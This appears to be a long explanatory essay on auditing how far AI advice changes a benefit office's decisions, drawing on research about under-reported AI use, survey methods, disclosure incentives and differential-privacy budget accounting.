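*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) surveyed product managers at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its employees to use them, and examined usage records for the 731 who allowed it. The rank correlation between how often people said they used AI and how many queries they sent to Microsoft's Copilot was only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both measures put people in the same order. The question covered all generative AI tools and the records covered only Copilot, so the low correlation doesn't establish that anyone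 exaggerated. Among respondents who managed others, 68% said they encouraged their staff to use AI, but only 47% of the staff surveyed said their manager did so.

Marketing gives institutions a similar motive. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. A benefit office may also want to overstate its AI use, to justify what it spent on licences.

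Suppose the office tells officers to use the assistant on 70% of claims. Some officers open summaries and close them unread, which raises exposure from 500 claims a month to 700. If advice still reverses 50 decisions, the rate per advised decision falls from 10% to about 7%, and the assistant looks less influential although its influence hasn't changed. The count stays at 50, because an unread summary can't reverse a decision. This is a good reason to put the count before the rate in any published account, and to have no usage target.

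Both pressures can affect the same officer. If the office promotes its own assistant and bans private chatbots, an officer has reason to overstate use of the assistant and omit use of chatbots. Suppose officers use the assistant on 500 claims a month and chatbots on another 200, but report using the assistant on all 700. The total is right, but the ledger has the wrong product as the source of advice on 200 claims.

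### Comparing reports with records

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, ran two studies of paid research participants on the platform Prolific. In the first, they asked 504 people directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes.

Another 1,996 people answered through a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person read two lists of harmless statements, such as one about whether their latest study had involved audio or video. The researchers added the statement about AI use to one of the lists at random, and people reported only how many statements on each list were true. For example, if the average count is 1.40 without the AI statement and 1.54 with it, about 14% of people counted that statement. The actual estimate was 14.2%, and its difference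 from the direct answer was not statistically significant. However, the margin of error ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, so some people may have concealed their AI use when asked directly.

The second study examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 people, 68.4% of whom had used ChatGPT on at least one Prolific submission. But the researchers found AI assistance in only 7,100 of the group's 712,930 submissions, or 1%. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

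The 68.4% and 11.3% figures come from different groups, so the gap between them doesn't show that five in six users lied. The survey took people whether or not they used AI, while everyone in the records study used ChatGPT at least once a week and had agreed to hand over their conversations. These donors averaged about 1,750 submissions over up to three years. One use was enough to count, and someone could honestly have forgotten it. An AI model classified the conversations, and its labels differed from a human's in 12 of 100 test cases. With so many submissions, a single false positive is enough to count a non-user as a user. The records could also undercount users, because three-quarters of the donors used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

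A rough calculation suggests that the focus on weekly users doesn't explain the whole gap. About 63% of the survey's participants used ChatGPT weekly. If those people resembled the donors, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the share of users would be 0.63 × 68.4%, or about 43%, which is still three times the list estimate. So some under-reporting seems likely, but forgetting and misclassification could account for much of the rest.

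For the benefit office, the concentration matters more than the gap. Workers on Prolific aren't benefit officers, but if private chatbot use were spread in the same way, 20 of the 30 officers might have tried it while one or two accounted for most of the affected claims. Asking officers "On how many of your last 20 claims did you use a chatbot?" would then be much better than asking "Have you ever used a chatbot?", which would be nearly useless.

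Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared participants' denials of AI use with their recorded behaviour. They paid people to answer a survey about drones, recorded copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether they had used AI, promising that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific said no. The researchers had flagged 8% of those who took the standard survey and 2% of those who took a longer version, because they had either copied questions and pasted in outside text or pasted an answer to each open question.

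On another platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of participants admitted to using AI. The researchers flagged 83.7%, including everyone who admitted it, so 22 of the 41 people flagged had denied using AI. The flags aren't proof, because a person can also paste text from a word processor. Many Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some answers may have come from coordinated accounts or random clicking. Still, the two platforms differed so much that the office shouldn't use a correction factor from another workplace. It also can't conclude that nobody uses AI because everyone says no in a survey.

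An experiment with undergraduates comes closest to the office's situation, because the students had permission to use AI and the researchers had logs of their use. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave students 35 minutes to learn a topic and write an essay. The AI group had a ChatGPT account already open. About a week later, the researchers asked these students what they had used it for.

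| Use of AI | Students who reported it | Students whose logs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

Students reported about four-fifths of the AI use for explanations that appeared in their logs, but only three-fifths of the use for drafting. Forgetting would reduce both figures, and an AI model sorted the log entries, so its categories may not match the students' own. But the larger shortfall in drafting and editing is consistent with people being more willing to admit asking for help than having the work done for them. Students were much less likely to under-report whether they had used AI at all, with the AI group exceeding the other group by 61 percentage points in self-reports and 66 in the logs. If an institution only permits AI use, its officers may therefore report that they used a chatbot but not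 that it wrote the reasons for a refusal.

### Questions that protect the person who answers

Stanley Warner's original version of the coin-flip survey used a spinner. Each officer spins it in private. With probability p it points to "I used a private chatbot on a claim last month", and otherwise to "I did not use a private chatbot on a claim last month". The officer answers yes or no to whichever statement comes up, and nobody else sees which one it was. If π is the true share of users, the share of yes answers is

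λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.7 and 46% of officers answer yes, the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.4, or 40%.

The method works badly for an office with 30 officers. Even if all of them answer, the spinner alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so an estimate of 40% could mean a true rate anywhere from about zero to 80%. Asking each officer about 20 separate claims would produce 600 answers and reduce the standard error to about 5 points, but it would weaken the protection, because each answer reveals a little more about the officer. An officer who used a chatbot on all 20 claims would answer yes about 14 times, and one who never used it about six times, so anyone with the full set of answers could usually tell them apart. It would be better for an outside body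 to ask 600 staff across 20 similar offices one question each, though this would give only an average for the group, not a figure for each office.

The estimate also depends on people following the instructions. Suppose one in five officers, users and non-users alike, says no whatever the spinner shows. The share of yes answers falls from 46% to 36.8%, and the estimate falls from 40% to 17%. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that methods meant to encourage honest answers can fail because they confuse people or make the question seem more sensitive. Having to use a spinner may well make officers think that chatbot use is a serious matter.

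The list method needs no spinner, but *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) explains that it assumes people count truthfully and that the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. It also needs many more people than a direct question. In the Prolific survey, the list estimate's margin of error was about 1.6 times as wide as the direct question's, even with four times as many participants. To be as precise, it would have needed about ten times as many participants as the direct question.

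For a small office, a direct question on an anonymous form is probably the best start. On Prolific, it gave nearly the same answer as the list, and officers will understand it. The form should state which uses the rules allow, cover the past week, and have separate questions about looking up a rule, drafting a letter and deciding an outcome. The indirect methods are more useful for a large department that has reason to think its staff don't trust the form.

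### Making disclosure cheaper than concealment

Surveys give totals, but the ledger also needs to know which claims involved AI advice, and for that officers have to put their names to their reports. Economists who study law enforcement treat this as a choice between two costs. Let c be what disclosure costs an officer, F what the officer loses if the office discovers concealment, and q the probability of discovery. An officer who cares only about these costs will disclose if

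qF > c, or q > c / F.

If disclosure costs 100 and the fine for concealment is 500, the probability of detection must exceed 20% for concealment to cost more on average than disclosure. This threshold is the cost of disclosure divided by the fine.

| Situation | Cost of disclosure | Cost if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Colleagues also think less of those who disclose | 150 | 500 | 30% |
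| The office ends discipline for those who disclose | 40 | 500 | 8% |
| The office doubles the fine | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Doubling the fine also doubles the harm of a false accusation. Managers may be reluctant to impose the larger fine, and a penalty has little effect if nobody applies it. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 completed submissions in which people had used ChatGPT despite explicit instructions not to, and the people who ran those studies paid for all 60. The chance of losing payment was therefore probably below 5%, far too low to make anyone confess.

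Detection of 20% is demanding if the officer decides claim by claim. Suppose a colleague audits 5% of claims by asking the officer to explain how they reached the decision, and this reveals chatbot use half the time, which is probably optimistic. The chance of detection for any one claim is 2.5%. But if an officer chooses once a year whether to declare the habit or hide it, and both costs arise only once, the chance of detection over n uses is

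1 − 0.975ⁿ.

This chance exceeds 20% from the ninth use and reaches 95% at 120 uses. Random audits therefore give heavy users a strong reason to report their use and occasional users almost none. If use is as concentrated among heavy users as it was on Prolific, the office would learn about most of the affected claims.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows how to reward people who report themselves. Suppose the fine is 500 and the chance of detection is 10%, so someone who breaks a rule and hides it expects to lose 50. If the authority fines anyone who confesses 49, rule-breakers do slightly better by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, so the offer barely encourages it, and the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess.

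The office could go further and remove the penalty for disclosure while keeping penalties for concealment, because its aim is to learn about AI advice rather than to prevent it. Embarrassment and fear for their jobs could still deter officers from disclosing. If an officer counts these as a loss of 100 and expects to lose 50 by concealing, the officer will stay silent even with no penalty for disclosure. Clear rules and the promise about staffing may do more to encourage disclosure than a lower fine.

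An amnesty applies the same idea to the past. The office might give officers until the end of March to list earlier claims on which they used private chatbots, with no discipline for anyone who does. The lists could be valuable because the office's estimate of the summary's effect depends heavily on how much hidden chatbot use it assumes. The office should offer the amnesty only once, with a firm deadline, because officers who expect another one next year have less reason to report now.

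The office can't promise to ignore everything it learns. If an officer pasted a claimant's medical details into a private chatbot, data-protection law may require the office to report a breach. If the chatbot was wrong about a rule, the office has to reopen the claims affected by the error. The terms should say that officers are safe from discipline but that their decisions can still be corrected. Otherwise the first officer to disclose will feel tricked, and others won't come forward.

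The office can also use audits to correct the totals, in the same way that it compared its logs with the staff diary. Suppose officers declare chatbot use on 90 claims in a month, and random audits find 30 uses, of which officers had declared 12, or 40%. The estimated total is 90 / 0.4, or 225, but with only 30 audited uses, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 155 to 400. As with the diary, the estimate would be too low if officers left some uses undeclared and also hid them from the audits.

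### Vendors' totals as an outside check

When the institution itself wants to keep the figure low, a vendor's records can correct it where officers can't, at least for the products the office buys. Suppose the ledger shows 8,000 claims decided with the AI summary in a year, while the assistant's maker counts 9,400 summaries. The difference could be innocent, since some claims need a second summary after new evidence arrives and some summaries belong to training files. The vendor should therefore count distinct live claims. If it finds 8,900, at least 900 claims with summaries are missing from the ledger, and someone has to find out whether officers opened those summaries.

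An outside auditor should receive the list directly from the vendor, because an office that wants a low total could otherwise trim both records to match. But a vendor that bills by use or advertises its popularity gains from a high count, though the office has good reason to dispute an inflated invoice.

Vendors' totals can't show most use of personal accounts, and the office should not demand its staff's private conversations. Officers could donate them to an independent researcher, as the Prolific participants did, but only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for that study completed it and donated their histories. If the heaviest users are the least willing to donate, the resulting estimate of AI use will be too low.

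Workers' and firms' reports of AI use can differ, and either can be higher. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares AI use as European workers and firms reported it in 2024. Firms in Slovenia reported about as much use as firms in Germany and Austria, but Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much as German and Austrian workers. The paper suggests that firms report more in some groups because AI runs in the background where workers can't see it, and that workers report more in others because they use chatbots their employers don't record.

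If the benefit office's staff don't recognise the amber score as AI and leave out 1,000 claims that involved it, and the vendors' records miss 1,000 claims that involved private chatbots, the two totals will match but both will be wrong. So the auditor has to compare them product by product. Even a perfect match would confirm only the ledger's count of exposure.

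## Setting a limit and reading a year's account

The office can publish the ledger's total and leave the response to managers and the public, or it can set an influence limit in advance and state what happens when the total reaches it. Privacy researchers have studied both arrangements, and the mathematics differs between them.

### A running total or a stopping rule

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) calls the running total an odometer. After each use of the data, it gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far, and with high probability all these bounds hold. A filter starts with a privacy budget. Before each use, it checks the losses and returns "continue" or "halt", so that the total is very unlikely to exceed the budget.

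Both cover a case that the composition rules don't. Those rules work only if the analyst fixes in advance the number of questions and the ε for each. An analyst who keeps asking until an answer passes some threshold might stop after two questions or two thousand, so nobody can state the total loss beforehand.

Rogers and colleagues proved that plain addition still works in this situation for both odometers and filters. The advanced composition formula can fail if someone applies it directly to whatever losses have occurred. A bound of the same kind is still possible for filters, but an odometer's bound sometimes has to be slightly looser because an odometer has no budget fixed in advance.

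Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, later found a filter about as tight as advanced composition. For a budget ε and a small failure probability δ, use may continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + ½ Σεᵢ² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the use about to happen. With a budget of 5 and δ at one in a million, this allows 77 uses at 0.1 each, where plain addition allows 50. The analyst can also change the size of each use along the way.

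More exact accounting isn't always valid. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that tracks the whole distribution of each query's privacy loss instead of one number. It proves that an analyst who adapts to earlier results can push the loss past the intended budget, though only by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) examines when this kind of filter is valid.

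The benefit office has no guaranteed ε, so it can't use these formulas. Its later uses do depend on earlier ones, since officers who found the summary helpful in March will open it more often in April. A count of changed decisions still adds up correctly, but the dependence matters for estimates, because the office may check them repeatedly and act on the first alarming result. If it tests each month separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To bring that down to 5%, it would need margins of error nearly 50% wider. It could instead choose one date in advance and act only on that date's result.

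A hard limit has a practical drawback as well. *But Can You Use It?* (2024) argues that a system that answers questions from a fixed privacy budget will eventually become useless, and that its managers must divide the budget before they know what people will ask. Government agencies are unlikely to want one. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) considers tracking privacy loss without blocking anything, but objects that totals in real systems grow so fast that the guarantee soon means almost nothing. An influence total doesn't have this problem because it can't exceed 100% of decisions. So the office can keep a running total for everything and save its limits for decisions where a mistake would be hard to undo.

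### When the count starts again

Most working systems renew their budgets, and Apple's early system is a warning about how. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its users' devices, but did not publish the settings. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by taking the software apart. Each record had an ε of only 1 or 2. But the system allowed several records a day, and the daily allowances for new words, emoji, search hints and links into apps came to

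4 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 16.

The allowance renewed every day, so the permitted loss could reach 5,840 in a year and keep growing without limit. On Macs, where the links feature did not yet work, the real maximum was 6 a day. Unused allowance also carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days had a balance of 20. If that person typed in ten languages, the system could then send ten emoji records a day for two days.

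Apple's settings have since become much easier to find. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in December 2017, explains that the company sets an ε for each event and a daily limit on records for each use, and discards the identifiers that would link one record to another. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted converted Apple's documented settings into daily totals, which range from 2 for types of health data to 16 for new words and add up to 54 per user per day. The true privacy loss is probably lower, because Apple separates and shuffles the records. Apple has also extended the method to its AI features, starting with the prompts people type to create custom emoji, but its post about this gives no ε. Harvard's engineering school describes a new public registry of differential privacy systems that includes Apple's, although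 the organisations report their own entries. Neither of Apple's two descriptions mentions a lifetime limit.

Other companies' privacy limits cover widely varying periods. In Ted's list, Microsoft's guarantee for Windows app-usage data covers six hours, while LinkedIn caps what each marketer can learn in a month. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) calls renewing the limit "very problematic", because reusing old data can multiply the worst-case privacy loss by the number of renewals. For example, LinkedIn's monthly report on job skills draws on five years of data, so an unchanged entry appears in 60 reports, and a loss of 0.1 each time adds up to 6.

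The benefit office can fairly start a new count each month because the claims are new, but the consultants' checklist and the habits officers have picked up from the AI continue from one month to the next. The office should therefore keep an annual total that never resets, and leave each standing rule in the ledger until someone withdraws it. It should also cancel any unused allowance at the end of each period. If the limit were 50 reversals a month and advice led to only 20 a month for ten months, carrying over the balance would permit 350 in the eleventh.

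A month is also too short for a limit that depends on a trial. With a month's claims, 500 in each group, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates is about 6 points. A quarter's claims reduce it to 3.5, so a quarter is about the shortest practical period.

### Separate limits for different decisions

McMillan and colleagues' 2022 design for Apple's devices sets one limit for each analysis and another for each type of data it reads. In their hypothetical settings, an analysis may use 0.5 in total, while queries may use up to 1 on phrases the user has typed but only 0.3 on the user's age group. A query that would use 0.4 to read both phrases and age group is within the limits for the analysis and for phrases but exceeds the limit for age, so the device rejects it. The device also checks that enough people will contribute to hide any one answer, and that the analysis hasn't reached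 its limit on reports. It deducts from the budgets only if the query passes every check.

The office could set limits by class of decision in the same way, and hold a claim that belongs to several classes to the strictest of their limits. A new claim from someone who faces eviction would have to meet the limits for both eviction cases and new claims. The office would also need an overall limit, so that managers can't get around the class limits by inventing a new class. Tang and colleagues found this weakness in Apple's system, where the company could add new types of data, each with its own limit, without telling anyone. In a test version of the next iPhone software, new types of data and higher settings had raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29.

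A limit has to be far enough above normal influence that chance rarely triggers it. In the earlier trial, advice raised officers' agreement with the AI by 19 points, so the gross change rate was at least 19%. With a limit of 22 points, a quarterly trial would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. If the true figure had risen to 25 points, the trial would miss the rise about 2% of the time. The office keeps its eviction cases, about 300 a quarter, out of trials, so for those it can count how often officers change their judgement after recording a first one. Since people tend to stick to their first answers, that limit should be lower, perhaps 10%.

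### What happens at the limit

A privacy filter halts automatically when it reaches its limit, which makes sense when every further use does some harm. But halting good advice can lead to more wrong decisions. In the earlier example of 50 reversals in a month, 40 were corrections and ten were mistakes, so the advice prevented a net 30 wrong decisions. The table shows four ways the office can respond when it reaches the limit, assuming 1,000 advised claims a month and ten extra minutes to read each one without advice.

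| Response | Extra wrong decisions a month | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the advice off | 30 | 167 hours of reading |
| Have officers decide first, then see the advice | 15, if half the reversals disappear | 167 hours of reading |
| Switch to an independent product that corrects 30 mistakes and introduces 12 | 12 | A new contract and a new trial |
| Review the reversals and raise the limit | 0 | 25 hours, at half an hour per reversal |

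Switching products doesn't reduce the office's dependence on AI as a whole, so it makes sense only when the limit applies to a single underlying model. The new product also has to be independent of the old one, or it will make the same mistakes.

When the advice is good, review takes by far the least work of the possible responses. The 25-hour estimate depends on officers having recorded their first judgements. Without those records, the office wouldn't know which decisions the advice reversed and would have to recheck a larger sample. However, managers under pressure can approve every increase, and then the limit has no effect. A review also leaves the advice in use even if it is bad. If the figures were reversed, so that ten changes were corrections and 40 were mistakes, each week of delay would add about seven wrong decisions.

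A reasonable compromise is to start a review at once, with a two-week deadline, and have officers decide eviction cases before seeing the product's output in the meantime. If the reviewers find more mistakes than corrections, the office switches the product off. If they find the opposite, someone outside the managers' line of command can raise the limit for one quarter and publish the reason. If the deadline passes with no decision, officers should decide every claim before seeing the output until there is one.

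### The office's figures for the year

The office made 12,000 decisions, and it estimates from its logs and staff diary that 7,500 of them involved AI advice. Its trial found that advice raised the approval rate by 5 percentage points, plus or minus 3.5. Multiplying these gives

7,500 × 0.05 = 375 changed outcomes,

or 3.1% of all decisions. At the ends of the trial's margin of error, 1.5 and 8.5 points, the result is 0.9% and 5.3%.

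That range accounts only for chance variation in the trial. The calculation also assumes that unlogged advice affects decisions the same way logged advice does, that 7,500 is exactly right, and that a change to refusal cancels a change to approval. The effects of dropping these assumptions differ greatly.

| Assumption changed | Changed outcomes | Share of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 3.1% |
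| Unlogged advice has no effect | 300 | 2.5% |
| Unlogged advice has twice the effect | 450 | 3.8% |
| Unlogged advice pushes as hard towards refusal | 225 | 1.9% |
| Officers hid their phone use, and 10,500 decisions had advice | 525 | 4.4% |
| Same, and unlogged advice has twice the effect | 750 | 6.3% |
| Changes in opposite directions don't cancel | 1,425 | 11.9% |

The logs cover 6,000 of the 7,500 decisions, so even a large error about the other 1,500 changes the total by less than one and a half points. Officers may well use private chatbots for the claims they find hardest, which would make doubling more likely than no effect.

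Hidden phone use also makes the trial understate AI's effect, so the account is further off than the table suggests. If officers used a chatbot on 4,000 of the year's claims, they probably also used one on about a third of the claims where the trial withheld the office's own tools. If the chatbot had the same effect as those tools, the true effect would be 5 / (1 − 1/3), or 7.5 points. Applied to 10,500 decisions, this gives about 790 changed outcomes, or 6.6%. That is more than double the main estimate and outside its stated range.

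The choice between net and gross makes the largest difference. At the gross rate of 19%, advice changed the outcome of about 1,425 claims, and a claimant whose approval became a refusal is not helped when another claimant's refusal becomes an approval. The office should therefore lead with the 12% and give the 3.1% as the overall shift towards approval. It should also compare the gross rate with the limit. At 19 points, the rate is only just below the limit of 22, given a margin of about 3 points.

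The trial covered about three months, so the annual figure depends on its result holding all year. If a model update in July doubled the net effect, the total would be about 560 and the share 4.7%. Neither the 7,500 nor the 5 points includes the consultants' checklist, which needs its own line. If the checklist affected 1,200 self-employed claimants and raised refusals among them by 0 to 10 points, the line would be "0 to 120 refusals, not measured".

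### Checking the account from outside

An outside auditor should start with the decisions that the ledger lists as free of AI. The logs and the diary together cover 6,600 decisions, which leaves 5,400. If the estimate of 7,500 is right, 900 of those 5,400 involved AI advice, or one in six. If officers hid their phone use as in the table, 3,900 did, or nearly three in four. The auditor can draw 60 of the 5,400 at random from the case software and ask each officer, with a promise of no discipline, how they reached the decision. The auditor should expect about ten admissions in the first case and about 43 in the second, or about five and 22 if only half the officers were candid. A result near 20 would be ambiguous and should prompt a larger sample.

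The auditor should check the trial separately. The software should have split the 3,140 claims almost evenly. A split as uneven as 1,650 to 1,490 would happen by chance less than once in 200 trials, so it would suggest that someone had moved claims between groups or lost records. The auditor should also compare the trial with its registration, recalculate the result from the original decisions, and look for registered trials that the office never published.

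The limit may not work as described. Tang and colleagues tested Apple's software by changing its settings and watching what the code did. Apple had made the settings hard to alter, but anyone with full administrator rights on the computer could edit the remaining balance directly. The balance also jumped twice in six months for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The auditor can run a similar test on a copy of the office's system by setting the limit to one reversal, entering two, and seeing whether anything happens. The office should also list everyone who can edit the balance and explain each sudden change. McMillan and colleagues propose that the device log each query and everything it sends out. The office could likewise keep a permanent log of each charge, correction and increase in the limit.

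Finally, the auditor should recalculate the total using the number of advised decisions estimated from the sample of 60. If 20 officers admit to using AI, the estimate rises from 7,500 advised decisions to 8,400 (6,600 + 5,400 / 3). At a gross rate of 19%, AI changed about 1,600 outcomes, or 13.3% of all decisions. The office should publish the auditor's figure beside its own, with the number of officers who declined to answer.
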